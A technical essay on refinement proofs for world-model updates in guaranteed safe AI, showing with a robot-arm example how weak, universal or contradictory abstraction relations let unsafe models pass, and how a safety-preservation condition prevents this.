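# Weak and vacuous abstraction relations in refinement proofs for world-model updates

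## Safety proofs, world models and refinement

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will always meet a stated requirement. The proof is about a world model, which is a formal description of the system's environment. The model gives the states the environment can be in, the states it can start from, and the steps that can take it from one state to another. Developers replace the model when, for example, someone moves a wall, a better sensor becomes available, or an engineer finds a mistake. The safety proof is about the old model, so it doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

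One way to keep the guarantee is to prove that the new model refines the old one, which means roughly that it allows only behaviour the old model already allowed, and therefore no new dangerous behaviour. Such a proof depends on an abstraction relation, which someone must write to specify which new states correspond to which old ones. If the relation is too permissive, almost any new model can pass, including models the proof was meant to exclude. The proof checker will report no error, because every step of the proof is valid.

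### Guaranteed safe AI

This problem comes up most naturally in guaranteed safe AI, a framework named in a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing can reveal failures but can't establish that none are left, and it calls for AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its environment. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked book of driving rules, and the world model a set of scenarios with formal models of other road users, the road and the weather.

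An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. The AI system's policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some things are hard to assign probabilities to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a range of possibilities and requiring the system to be safe under each. The specification $\psi$ assigns a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ computes or estimates that value. The system counts as guaranteed safe when the verifier's output lies in some permissible range.

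All three ingredients are hard to get right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formally verifying the plans of agents built on language models, reports that automatic translation of natural language into formal specifications mostly yields well-formed formulas, but that these often have the wrong meaning. It also reports that no current approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to meaning and useful. The world model is harder still because it has to be updated as the world changes.

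### Why a proof lapses when the model changes

The verifier $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ takes the world model $m$ as an argument. If a new model $m'$ replaces $m$, the old result is still true of $m$, but $m$ is no longer in use. The verifier's result for $m'$ is unknown, even if the policy and the specification haven't changed.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that a proof is only as reliable as its model. If a policy provably meets its specification for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then one should believe that the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, that bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps, however good the proof is. So they recommend watching the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and handing over to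 a trustworthy backup if they appear. Switching the system off is not always enough, because a car at speed, for example, still needs a controller. A handover protects people in the moment, but the developers still need to replace a world model they know is wrong.

Changes of this sort are routine in any open setting. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never seen them there. Delgrange proposes that verification run continuously while the agent revises its model, with the verifier marking such a route as uncertified until there is evidence about it.

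Once the developers have a new model, they can verify everything again from scratch or change the model and the proof together. Fulton and Platzer (2019) take the second approach in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that earlier methods for provably safe learning give no formal guarantee once the assumptions about the environment fail. They introduced the "verification-preserving model update", a procedure that takes a model with its safety proof and returns a modified model with a modified proof. Their system uses such updates to build a set of candidate models in advance, acts only in ways that are safe under every remaining candidate, and discards a candidate when observations contradict it.

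With refinement, developers keep the old safety proof unchanged and add a second proof that links the new model to the old one. A refinement gate is a rule that accepts a world-model update only with a machine-checked proof of this kind. Whether the second proof takes less work than a new safety proof depends on how much the two models differ. It should for a modest update, such as a finer sensor, because most of the new model's steps will have an obvious counterpart in the old one.

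### States, steps and behaviours

To keep the definitions simple, assume that there are no probabilities, so a step is either possible or impossible. Assume also that the AI system's policy is fixed, so a single model covers both the system and its environment. A world model consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $I \subseteq S$ of starting states, and a step relation, written $s \to s'$ when the model allows a step from $s$ to $s'$. A run is a sequence of states that begins in $I$ and follows the step relation. A state is reachable if some run includes it. If the safety specification marks certain states as safe, the model satisfies it when every reachable state is safe, even if $S$ also contains unsafe states that are unreachable.

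*Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995), a standard reference on the subject, uses a similar set-up but also labels each step with an action. Some actions are external, meaning visible from outside, and one is internal. A trace is the sequence of external actions in a run, and a system's behaviour is the set of its traces. In the sense that matters for safety, one system refines another when every trace of the new system is also a trace of the old.

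We can compare the behaviour of two models only if both describe something in the same terms. The labels provide this shared description, which we call the observation. In software, the right observation is usually obvious. *Flexible Refinement Proofs in Separation Logic* (Bílý, Matheja and Müller, 2021) gives the example of a small program that prints whole numbers in ascending order, where the observation is the output stream. The abstract model has one counter, which may start at any number from zero up. The actual program starts at zero and uses two parallel threads, one printing the even numbers and the other the odd ones. The two have little in common internally, but the program refines the model because the model allows every output the program can produce.

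The same example shows the direction of refinement, which can be confusing because a refined model usually looks bigger, with more detail and often more states. It must not, however, allow behavior that the abstract model rules out. The program can fix where counting starts, since the abstract model left that open, but it would not be a refinement if it could print a number twice.

### The abstraction relation and forward simulation

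An interesting model has infinitely many runs, so we can't compare them one at a time. The usual method, forward simulation, reduces the comparison to checks on single states and single steps. It starts from an abstraction relation $R$, a set of pairs $(x, d)$ where $x$ is a state of the new model and $d$ is a state of the old one. If $(x, d)$ is in $R$, then $d$ counts as a description, in the old model's terms, of the situation that $x$ describes.

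The relation goes by several names. Bílý and colleagues call it a coupling invariant. In Event-B, a widely used method for building verified models by stepwise refinement, it is called a gluing invariant. Hoang (2013), in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, gives an example from a course-booking system. The more abstract model keeps a set of open courses and a separate list of who has registered for what. The more detailed model replaces both with one table that assigns to each open course its set of participants. The gluing invariant is that the open courses are exactly those with an entry in the table, and that each open course has the same participants in the list as in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "abstraction relation" itself in a footnote about world models formally verified as sound simplifications of physics, where it connects a detailed account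 of the world with a coarser one.

Sometimes the relation is a function, so each new state has exactly one old counterpart. Abadi and Lamport (1988) studied such functions in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. Lynch and Vaandrager use the word "refinement" only for these functions, a narrower usage than the one here. Forward simulation also allows a new state to have several old counterparts.

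For $R$ to be a forward simulation it has to meet two obligations. The start obligation is that each starting state of the new model has a counterpart among the starting states of the old:

$$\forall x \in I_{\text{new}} \;\; \exists d \in I_{\text{old}} : \;\; (x, d) \in R$$

The step obligation is that whenever $R$ pairs $x$ with $d$, and the new model can step from $x$ to $x'$, the old model can make some step from $d$ to a state $d'$ that $R$ pairs with $x'$:

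$$\forall (x, d) \in R \;\; \forall x' \text{ with } x \to_{\text{new}} x' \;\; \exists d' \text{ with } d \to_{\text{old}} d' : \;\; (x', d') \in R$$

Hesselink (2018) labels these conditions F0 and F1 in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*. His third condition concerns extra requirements, such as fairness, that the models here don't have. Lynch and Vaandrager's version also lets the old system match one new step with several steps, or with none, provided that the external actions agree. Hoang's proof rule for Event-B has the same form as the step obligation.

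The step obligation can be read as a game. An opponent picks any related pair and any step of the new model from it, and the prover must reply with a step of the old model that ends in a related pair. If the prover always has a reply, a short induction covers whole runs. For any run of the new model, $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, the start obligation gives an old starting state $d_0$ related to $x_0$. The step obligation, applied to $(x_0, d_0)$ and the step to $x_1$, gives $d_1$, and so on for as long as the run lasts. This builds a run of the old model in which each $d_i$ is related to $x_i$. Lynch and Vaandrager's soundness theorem is the version with labels, in which every trace of the new system is a trace of the old if a forward simulation exists.

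Refinement in this direction lets safety proofs about the old model carry over to the new one, but it doesn't establish whether either model fits the world. "Safety" here has the narrow technical meaning that something bad never happens. Requirements that something good eventually happens, such as the robot delivering the package, need more than this kind of refinement. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) extends forward simulation and four related methods to cover them.

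The checker tests whether a given relation $R$ meets the obligations, but a person or a program has to propose $R$, which isn't always easy. Said, Butler and Snook remark in *A Method of Refinement in UML-B*, a paper on a graphical front end for Event-B, that finding gluing invariants that are both sufficient and provable can be a significant task.

### A robot arm near a person

The following invented example illustrates the obligations and is small enough to check by hand. A robot arm works near a person, and its controller is supposed to keep them at least two metres apart.

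The old model records the distance $d$ in whole metres, rounded down. Its states are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can start in any of them, and $d$ changes by at most 1 per step. A state is safe if $d \geq 2$. The safety proof takes one line, since the model has no state below 2.

Then the workshop buys a better sensor. The new model counts half-metres, again rounded down, so its state is a number $x$ from 0 to 11, and $x$ also changes by at most 1 per step. Two metres is four half-metres, so a state is safe when $x \geq 4$. There are two candidate versions of the new model, and both can start anywhere from 4 to 11. In the confined version $x$ never drops below 4, while in the unconfined version it can reach any value from 0 to 11.

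Since both readings round down, there is an obviously right way to translate between them, which is to halve $x$ and drop any remainder:

$$R = \{(x, d) : d = \lfloor x/2 \rfloor\}$$

This is the exact relation. Written out, it is:

| New state $x$ | Actual distance | Old state $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | under 2 m | none |
| 4, 5 | 2 m to just under 3 m | 2 |
| 6, 7 | 3 m to just under 4 m | 3 |
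| 8, 9 | 4 m to just under 5 m | 4 |
| 10, 11 | 5 m to just under 6 m | 5 |

The confined version meets the start obligation because each of its eight starting states, from 4 to 11, has a counterpart from 2 to 5, and the old model can start in all of those. The step obligation covers 22 steps, 8 in which $x$ stays put and 14 in which it moves up or down by one. Six of the moves cross a metre boundary (from 5 to 6, for instance, or from 8 to 7), and the old model matches each of them by changing $d$ by 1. In the other 16 steps $d$ doesn't change, and the old model matches them by staying where it is. The confined version therefore refines the old model, and the gate accepts it.

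The proof would fail at the 16 steps in which $d$ does not change if the old model had required the distance to change at every step. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, illustrates this problem with a clock that displays only the hour, whose specification requires the hour to change at every step. When the minute display is uncovered, the hour stays the same for fifty-nine steps in a row, so the clock violates this specification even though its hour display behaves as before. Lamport's remedy is to write the coarse specification so that it permits steps in which nothing visible changes. The robot arm's condition, "changes by at most 1", permits such steps.

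The match holds in only one direction. The old model allows the distance to go from 5 to 4 to 3 in two steps. The new model doesn't, because getting from $x = 10$ to $x = 7$ takes three steps. This doesn't undermine the refinement, since the new model can rule out behavior that the old one allowed.

The unconfined version has all the steps of the confined one and some others, including the step from $x = 4$ to $x = 3$, which brings the person to within two metres of the arm. The exact relation pairs $x = 4$ with $d = 2$, and from there the old model can stay at 2 or go to 3. One of those states would have to be the counterpart of $x = 3$, but $\lfloor 3/2 \rfloor = 1$, and the old model has no state $d = 1$. The step obligation therefore fails and the gate rejects the update, which may be the more accurate model. If people in this workshop do come within two metres of the arm, the unconfined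 version is the correct description, and the developers have learned that their old guarantee no longer covers the situation.

With the exact relation, the gate separates the two versions correctly, and it rejects the unconfined one because $x = 3$ has no counterpart. Whether $x = 3$ has a counterpart depends on $R$, which somebody chose. Hesselink remarks, about simulations in a broader sense than the forward kind, that any relation containing a simulation is itself a simulation, so that "the smaller the simulation, the more information it carries." Suppose that $R$ had been less strict, and had matched $x = 3$ with $d = 2$ to allow for sensor error, or had matched every reading with every old state. Would the unconfined version pass, and if it did, what would the old safety proof still establish about the distance between the arm and the person?

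## What a refinement proof carries over to the new model

A forward simulation turns the old safety proof, which is about the old model's states, into a statement about the new model's states. The strength of that statement depends on the abstraction relation.

### The transfer result

If $R$ meets the start and step obligations, every reachable state of the new model has a counterpart among the reachable states of the old model.

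This follows from the induction over whole runs, which matches each run of the new model, state by state, with a run of the old one. Every reachable state of the new model lies on some run, so it is matched with a state of the old model that is also reachable, because that state lies on a run too.

The induction works because the relation is the same before and after each step, so the pair of states that ends one step can begin the next. *An algebra of alignment for relational verification* (2022) defines forward simulation more generally, allowing the relation after a step to differ from the one before it. The two relations are the same in data refinement, where a program changes how it represents its data. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* has a version for whole runs, the Execution Correspondence Theorem. Because the old and new runs may differ in length,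 the theorem uses an index mapping to record which old state matches which new one.

If the old model is safe, all its reachable states are safe, so every reachable new state has at least one safe counterpart:

$$\text{Reach}_{\text{new}} \subseteq \{x : \exists d \in \text{Safe}_{\text{old}} \text{ with } (x, d) \in R\}$$

Ruíz Barradas and Bert (2005), in *Proof Obligations for Specification and Refinement of Liveness Properties under Weak Fairness*, use the same construction for Event-B systems. If $p$ is a set of old states, its version in the new model is $r^{-1}[p]$, the set of new states with at least one counterpart in $p$. So a new state with one safe counterpart and one unsafe counterpart belongs to the new versions of both "safe" and "unsafe".

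The transfer result gives no smaller set than this one. If $R$ pairs a new state $x$ with an old starting state, then a new model that starts at $x$ and has no steps meets the start obligation through that pair and the step obligation because there are no steps to match. So $R$ meets both obligations for a model that reaches $x$. If the old model can start in any of its states, as in the robot arm example, this argument covers the whole set, and no smaller set would be correct for every new model that meets the obligations under $R$. If the old model has only a few starting states, a particular relation may rule out more new states, because every old state paired with a new state must be able to match that new state's steps. Finding the states it rules out takes a separate analysis.

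### The safety-preservation condition

The new model is safe if all its reachable states lie in $\text{Safe}_{\text{new}}$, the set of new states that count as safe. The transfer result doesn't mention that set. What is missing is a link between the two notions of "safe":

$$\forall (x, d) \in R : \;\; d \in \text{Safe}_{\text{old}} \Rightarrow x \in \text{Safe}_{\text{new}}$$

The safety-preservation condition requires every new state related to a safe old state to be safe. Under this condition, a reachable new state $x$ is safe because it has a safe counterpart in the old model. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because it only needs to hold for reachable old states $d$. Restricting it to those states helps if the old model contains states that count as safe but never occur, but checking it then requires knowing which old states are reachable.

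A relation can satisfy the condition and fail the step obligation, or the reverse, because the condition applies only to single pairs and the step obligation doesn't involve safety.

Proofs about loops in ordinary program verification have the same structure. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists what Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, must prove about a loop invariant, a statement meant to hold throughout a loop. The invariant must hold at the beginning, each iteration must preserve it, and once the loop has ended it must imply the postcondition, the result the program is supposed to deliver. The invariant "true" passes the first two checks for any loop but usually fails the third. In a refinement proof, the start and step obligations correspond to the first two checks, and safety preservation corresponds to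 the third. A refinement gate that requires only a forward simulation does not check safety preservation.

Some definitions of simulation do include the safety-preservation condition. Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, give four conditions under which properties carry over from an abstract system to a concrete one. Besides conditions on starting states and steps, they require the relation to be "consistent", meaning that if a basic property holds of an abstract state, it must hold of every concrete state paired with it. For the property "safe", this is the safety-preservation condition. *The Power of the Weak* (2018) defines bisimulation, a two-way form of simulation, with one clause that requires related states to have the same labels and another for matching steps. Copying only the clauses about steps leaves out the condition that links the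 relation to safety.

In the setting of Dams and colleagues, a very coarse relation is unhelpful but harmless. They mention an abstract system whose single state describes every concrete state. By consistency, a basic property can hold of that state only if it holds of all concrete states, so little can be proved. A world-model update is different because the old states have the label "safe" from the old proof before anyone writes the relation. Without the consistency requirement, a coarse relation extends that label to new states that nobody has examined.

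### The universal relation

The coarsest possible relation pairs every new state with every old one:

$$R_{\text{all}} = S_{\text{new}} \times S_{\text{old}}$$

If the old model has at least one starting state and every old state has at least one step out of it, then $R_{\text{all}}$ meets both obligations for any new model.

The relation $R_{\text{all}}$ pairs every new state with every old state. The start obligation therefore holds with any old starting state $d_0$ as the counterpart of every new starting state. The step obligation holds because, for any pair $(x, d)$ and any new step $x \to x'$, the old model can make some step $d \to d'$, and $(x', d')$ is also in $R_{\text{all}}$. Neither half of the proof uses any fact about the new model, so it would still work if that model described a different workshop. The transfer result is still true, but it now shows only that every reachable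 new state has a counterpart, which is true of every new state, reachable or not.

The assumptions that the old model has a starting state and never gets stuck are mild. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* defines an automaton as having at least one starting state. Lamport handled the clock without a minute display by letting the coarse model take steps that leave its state unchanged, and a model that can always take such a step never gets stuck. Allowing these steps is a sensible precaution against rejecting good updates, but it also ensures that the universal relation passes.

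The same trick works when the old model has some dead ends, provided it also has one endless run. The relation pairs every new state with every old state on that run, so the old model can match any step of the new model by moving to the next state on the run. If the run stays in a single state, each new state is related to exactly one old state, so requiring the relation to be a function wouldn't prevent this.

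The opposite extreme is the empty relation, which has no pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* notes that it is a bisimulation on any unlabelled graph, since there are no pairs whose steps need matching. The start obligation rules it out whenever the new model has a starting state, but no similar obligation excludes a relation with too many pairs.

More pairs don't always make a proof easier, though, because each added pair gives the opponent another place to start as well as giving the prover another possible reply. In the arm example, adding the pair $(3, 5)$ to the exact relation creates a step that the old model can't match. From $x = 3$ the unconfined version can step to $x = 4$, whose only counterpart is $d = 2$, and the old model can't get from 5 to 2 in one step. The universal relation avoids this problem because every reply is acceptable.

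The proof also depends on steps having no event names or outputs. Haque, D'Souza and colleagues (*Verification of a Generative Separation Kernel*, 2020) verified a small operating system that keeps programs isolated from one another, and required both models to return the same output at every step. Their introductory example is a program that stores a set of numbers between 0 and 3. The universal relation would pair a state in which 2 is in the set with a state in which it isn't. An operation that checks whether 2 is in the set would then return different answers in the two states, and the proof would fail.

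*Data Refinement Refined Resume* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) places a similar requirement on a program's final operation, which converts the internal state into data that the rest of the system uses. From a given concrete state, the concrete version may return only results that the abstract version could have returned from any abstract state paired with that concrete state. The arm models have neither outputs nor a final operation, so neither requirement would constrain the relation.

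### Three relations for the robot arm

Under the exact relation, none of the four unsafe readings, $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, has a counterpart, so the unconfined version of the new model fails.

The unconfined version would still fail if $x = 3$ were also matched with $d = 2$ to allow for sensor error, because it can step from $x = 3$ to $x = 2$, which has no counterpart. With that extra match, however, a version that stopped at $x = 3$, a metre and a half from the person, would pass.

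An engineer might prefer a uniform tolerance, on the grounds that the two sensors can disagree by up to a metre:

$$R_{\text{tol}} = \{(x, d) : |d - \lfloor x/2 \rfloor| \leq 1\}$$

The old counterparts under each relation are:

| New reading $x$ | Exact | Tolerant | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 3 | none | 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4, 5 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
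| 6, 7 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 8, 9 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10, 11 | 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The tolerant relation admits $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. To see whether this lets a dangerous model pass the proof, consider a one-metre version of the new model. As in the other models, $x$ starts anywhere from 4 to 11 and changes by at most 1 per step, but here it can drop as low as 2, which represents a distance of at least 1 metre and less than 1.5 metres.

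Each starting state has a counterpart from 2 to 5, and the old model can start in all of those. For the step obligation there are 22 related pairs, and each $x$ has two or three possible steps, which gives 63 cases. In 58 of them the old model can reply by staying where it is, because $d$ is still within a metre of the new value of $\lfloor x/2 \rfloor$. In the other five it has to move:

| New step | Old distance before | Old distance after |
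|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 to 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 to 10 | 3 | 4 |

All five moves are one metre long, which the old model allows, so the one-metre version passes. In one of its runs, the reading goes from 4 to 3 to 2. The old model can match this run by staying at $d = 2$ throughout, and the old safety proof correctly shows that $d = 2$ is safe. In the same run, however, the person comes within a metre and a half of the arm.

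The tolerant relation still rejects the unconfined version, because the step from $x = 2$ to $x = 1$ leads to a reading with no counterpart in the old model. A proof with this relation guarantees a distance of at least one metre, whereas the exact relation guarantees two. With the universal relation, the unconfined version passes too, but the proof no longer guarantees any minimum distance, because the old model can stay at $d = 2$ while $x$ goes from 4 down to 0.

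### Weak relations

A relation is weak relative to a safety property if it fails the safety-preservation condition, meaning that it pairs some unsafe new state with a safe old state. For the two-metre requirement, the tolerant relation is weak because it contains $(2, 2)$, and the universal relation is weak because it contains $(0, 2)$. The exact relation isn't weak, since every reading that has a counterpart is at least 4.

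A proof that uses a weak relation doesn't establish that the new model is safe, even when it is. The confined version, in which $x$ never drops below 4, is safe and passes with all three relations. But a model in which the person stands one metre from the arm at the start and never moves would also pass with the tolerant relation. A proof that uses such a relation is valid but vacuous, because it would also succeed for models it was meant to exclude.

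Whether an abstraction relation is weak depends on the requirement. If one metre were far enough, $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ would be safe readings, and the tolerant relation would satisfy the safety-preservation condition.

The number of counterparts a state has does not reliably show how weak a relation is. *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation* (2026) gives an example of two buffers that each store one number. The first has two slots for the number, left and right, and the second has three, A, B and C. The relation pairs full states that hold the same number, regardless of slot, and pairs the empty states with each other.

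Suppose the old model is the two-slot buffer, it accepts only numbers up to 100, and this limit is the safety property. A new state with 7 in slot A has two old counterparts, one with 7 on the left and one with 7 on the right. Both hold the same number as the new state, so the relation isn't weak, even though it doesn't depend on which slot holds the number.

Now suppose that slot C is on a publicly accessible machine, and the requirement is that it stays empty. The old model has no slot C, so all of its states meet the requirement. The relation pairs a new state that has 7 in slot C with an old state that has 7 on the left, so it is weak relative to this requirement.

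The exact relation for the arm also ignores some detail in $x$. A method by He and colleagues calculates the most permissive new operation that a given relation would accept. For the exact relation, that operation lets $x$ jump from 4 to 7 in one step, because in the old model this is only a move from 2 metres to 3. This is harmless if the requirement concerns distance. If it limited how fast the person may approach, someone would have to check the relation again.

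A gate that also requires safety preservation is sound for any relation, but a loose relation saves little work. Suppose someone chooses a set $X$ of new states and pairs each of them with every old state. The start obligation requires $X$ to contain all the new starting states, the step obligation requires that no step lead out of $X$, and safety preservation requires every state in $X$ to be safe. Proving this means verifying the new model from scratch, without any help from the old safety proof.

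### Stating "safe" in the new model's terms

The checker needs a definition of $\text{Safe}_{\text{new}}$ to check the safety-preservation condition. Sometimes the old definition works. *Compositional Reasoning for Shared-variable Concurrent Programs* (2016) proves that its form of refinement preserves invariants, and illustrates this with programs that compute a greatest common divisor. The abstract and concrete programs share the invariant $\gcd(a, b) = \gcd(A, B)$, which applies unchanged because both programs have the variables it mentions.

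The arm's new model has no variable $d$, so someone has to translate $d \geq 2$ into a statement about $x$. The correct translation is $x \geq 4$. An engineer who copies the number without converting the unit would write $x \geq 2$. With that definition, the tolerant relation satisfies the safety-preservation condition, and the gate certifies the one-metre version as safe. All the proofs are valid, but the definition of "safe" is now wrong.

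The translation can be avoided by computing the new definition from the relation, so that a new state counts as safe if it has a safe counterpart in the old model. The states that count as safe then form the set $r^{-1}[p]$ of Ruíz Barradas and Bert, where $p$ is the set of safe old states. This set accurately describes what the old proof carries over, but it can't be used to test the relation, because every relation satisfies the condition by definition. Under the universal relation, all twelve readings would count as safe, including $x = 0$.

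So the definition has to come from somewhere other than the relation. Proving the definition correct would require another statement of what "safe" means to compare it with. Somebody would have to write that statement too, so at some point a person has to read a definition and decide whether it matches what they meant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes the same limit in program verification, where an implementation can pass the verifier because its specification is too weak to capture the intended behaviour.

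The safety-preservation condition leaves the reviewer less to check. If the checker has confirmed the condition and both obligations, an error in the relation can't make an unsafe model pass as safe under the stated definition. For the arm, the reviewer then has to compare $x \geq 4$ with "at least two metres", and can leave the pairs in the relation to the checker.

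## Trivial refinements with a function, a contradiction or an empty model

An abstraction relation can be as permissive as the universal relation even if it is a function, with exactly one old counterpart for each new state. Requiring a function would rule out the universal relation, which gives every new state several old counterparts. It would still allow many legitimate relations, including the exact relation for the robot arm if we count only readings of 4 and above.

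### Constant maps

The function that sends every reading from 0 to 11 to $d = 2$ meets the start obligation because the old model can start at 2, and the step obligation because the old model can always stay at 2. This argument doesn't depend on how $x$ moves, so the unconfined version passes, as does a version in which the person starts at $x = 0$ and never leaves.

A reviewer would probably notice a constant map, and a rule could exclude it, for example by requiring every old state to be the counterpart of some new state. A function that is constant only some of the time is harder to exclude.

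### A map that depends on a flag

Suppose the new model also records whether the sensor is calibrating. A state is now a reading $x$ together with a flag that is on or off, and the abstraction function is

$$f(x, \text{flag}) = \begin{cases} \lfloor x/2 \rfloor & \text{if the flag is off} \\ 2 & \text{if the flag is on} \end{cases}$$

In the model, $x$ represents where the person actually is, so assuming two metres is not cautious if the person may be closer. An engineer could defend the choice as cautious because sensor readings are unreliable during calibration and two metres is the shortest distance the old model has.

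The new model starts with the flag off and $x$ between 4 and 11. While the flag is off, $x$ stays in that range and changes by at most 1 per step, as in the confined version. While the flag is on, $x$ can jump to any value from 0 to 11. The flag can go on or off only when $x$ is between 4 and 7, and $x$ doesn't change in that step. The old model has a reply to every step:

| New step | Old model's reply |
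|---|---|
| Flag off, $x$ changes by at most 1 | As for the confined version |
| Flag goes on at $x = 4$ or $5$ | Stay at 2 |
| Flag goes on at $x = 6$ or $7$ | Move from 3 to 2 |
| Flag on, $x$ jumps anywhere | Stay at 2 |
| Flag goes off at $x = 4$ or $5$ | Stay at 2 |
| Flag goes off at $x = 6$ or $7$ | Move from 2 to 3 |

The model therefore passes, although in one of its runs the flag goes on at $x = 4$, the person walks right up to the arm, and the flag goes off again once they are back at $x = 4$. The proof depends on the limits on switching. If the flag could go on at $x = 8$, the old model would have to get from 4 to 2 in one step.

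This function uses every old state and agrees with the exact relation whenever the flag is off, so tests of normal operation would not reveal a problem. But it maps 14 of the 20 new states to $d = 2$. A rule against mapping several new states to the same old state would be too strict, because even the exact relation maps both $x = 4$ and $x = 5$ to 2. The safety-preservation condition rejects both the constant map and the flag-dependent one, since each pairs $x = 0$ with a safe old state.

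### New events that refine "skip"

Event-B has a standard way to add steps that leave the old model's variables unchanged. An Event-B model consists of variables and events. Each event has a guard, which is the condition under which it can occur, and an action, which changes the variables. When modellers refine a model, they declare each event either new or a refinement of a particular old event. As Hoang explains, a new event must refine "skip", an event that is always possible and changes none of the old variables.

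Modellers need this rule to add detail. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a lift that can go to the top floor or the ground floor. A refined model adds events for opening and closing the doors, which refine skip because the old model has no doors. Even this harmless refinement doesn't preserve every property, since "the doors never close" is true of the old model but not of the new one.

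Whether an event refines skip depends on the abstraction relation. Boiten points out in *Introducing extra operations in refinement* that an event can change the new state and still refine skip only if several new states share an old counterpart. Modellers can choose any relation that meets the conditions for all the events together. The old model can't match the step from $x = 4$ to $x = 3$ under the exact relation, but the same step refines skip under the flag-dependent map whenever the flag is on.

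Besides the conditions that make up forward simulation, Event-B has four obligations that could stop a trivial refinement:

| Obligation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whenever an event's guard holds, its action has a possible result. The model also has at least one starting state. |
| Guard strengthening | Whenever an event can occur in the new model, the old event it refines can occur too. |
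| Deadlock freedom | Whenever the old model can take some step, so can the new one. |
| Convergence | New events can't go on forever without an old event in between. |

Modellers don't always have to prove convergence or deadlock freedom. In Hoang's account, events are exempt from convergence by default, and modellers typically add deadlock freedom by hand as a theorem. *GeneSyst* (Bert, Potet and Stouls, 2010) includes convergence among the obligations and describes deadlock freedom, under another name, as "usually required".

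Feasibility and deadlock freedom don't rule out the constant map, because the new model can have ordinary, possible steps. Guard strengthening might rule it out. If the old model had separate events for approaching, retreating and staying put, a new "approach" event could not refine the old one, because the constant map always gives the old state 2, where the old model can't approach. But the modeller could avoid this by declaring that the new "approach" refines "stay put", so guard strengthening blocks the constant map only if someone other than the modeller decides which events correspond.

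### How far convergence limits the trick

To prove convergence, a modeller finds a variant, a non-negative integer that decreases every time a new event occurs. The old arm model has one event, "$d$ changes by at most 1", which allows $d$ to stay the same. If the modeller declares that every step of the new model refines this event, there are no new events, so the convergence obligation doesn't apply.

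A stricter gate could treat every step that leaves $d$ unchanged as a new event. If the gate also required deadlock freedom, the constant map would fail for every new model that has a starting state, because the model would be allowed neither to run forever nor to stop. But the safe confined version would also fail, because a person can sway between $x = 6$ and $x = 7$ forever while $d$ stays at 3.

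A compromise would be to require convergence only for the steps taken during calibration. The flag-dependent map can still satisfy this requirement by using a countdown. Switching the flag on sets a counter to 10, and each calibration step lowers it by one. The last calibration step returns $x$ to between 4 and 7, and then the flag is switched off. The two switching steps refine the old event and the calibration steps refine skip, with the counter as the variant. This version meets all four obligations, yet the person can still reach $x = 0$. Convergence limits how long each calibration lasts, but not where the person goes during calibration or how often it happens, and the two-metre requirement fails as soon as $x$ drops below 4.

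Boiten uses a similar counter in an example about a queue. The old model stores the queue as an unordered collection, and the new one stores it as a list. Sorting the list refines skip, and so does a useless operation that moves the first item to the end. Either could run forever, but a flag or a counter prevents that. Boiten calls it "somewhat disappointing" that the useless operation is subject to exactly the same constraints as sorting.

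Modellers also omit convergence checks in practice. In *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B*, Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025) built an automatic checker and tried it on existing case studies. In a model of a railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, they found an event that refined *skip* and could occur forever without changing anything. In a model of a hemodialysis machine, the event that sets the patient's values was always possible. They had to change both models.

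Event-B also lets modellers postpone the proof by labelling an event "anticipated". Such an event must not increase the variant, and it has to converge in a later refinement. In the development strategy that Schneider and colleagues describe, no anticipated events may remain in the final model. A world model that keeps changing has no final version, so a refinement gate would need its own deadline for these proofs.

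### A contradictory relation and an impossible start

The remaining failures don't require a weak relation. An abstraction relation is often a list of conditions that must all hold, and these can contradict each other. Suppose one engineer writes $d = \lfloor x/2 \rfloor$ and another, forgetting the change of unit, adds $d = x$. Both conditions hold only when $x = 0$ and $d = 0$, but $d = 0$ isn't a state of the old model. The relation is therefore empty, and only the start obligation rules it out.

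Now suppose the new model's starting condition is also wrong, and requires $x \geq 12$ when $x$ only goes up to 11. The model then has no starting states, so the start obligation also holds, and the update passes regardless of what steps the model contains. The conclusion is true, since a model that can't start never reaches an unsafe state, but it is useless to the people in the workshop because the arm there does start.

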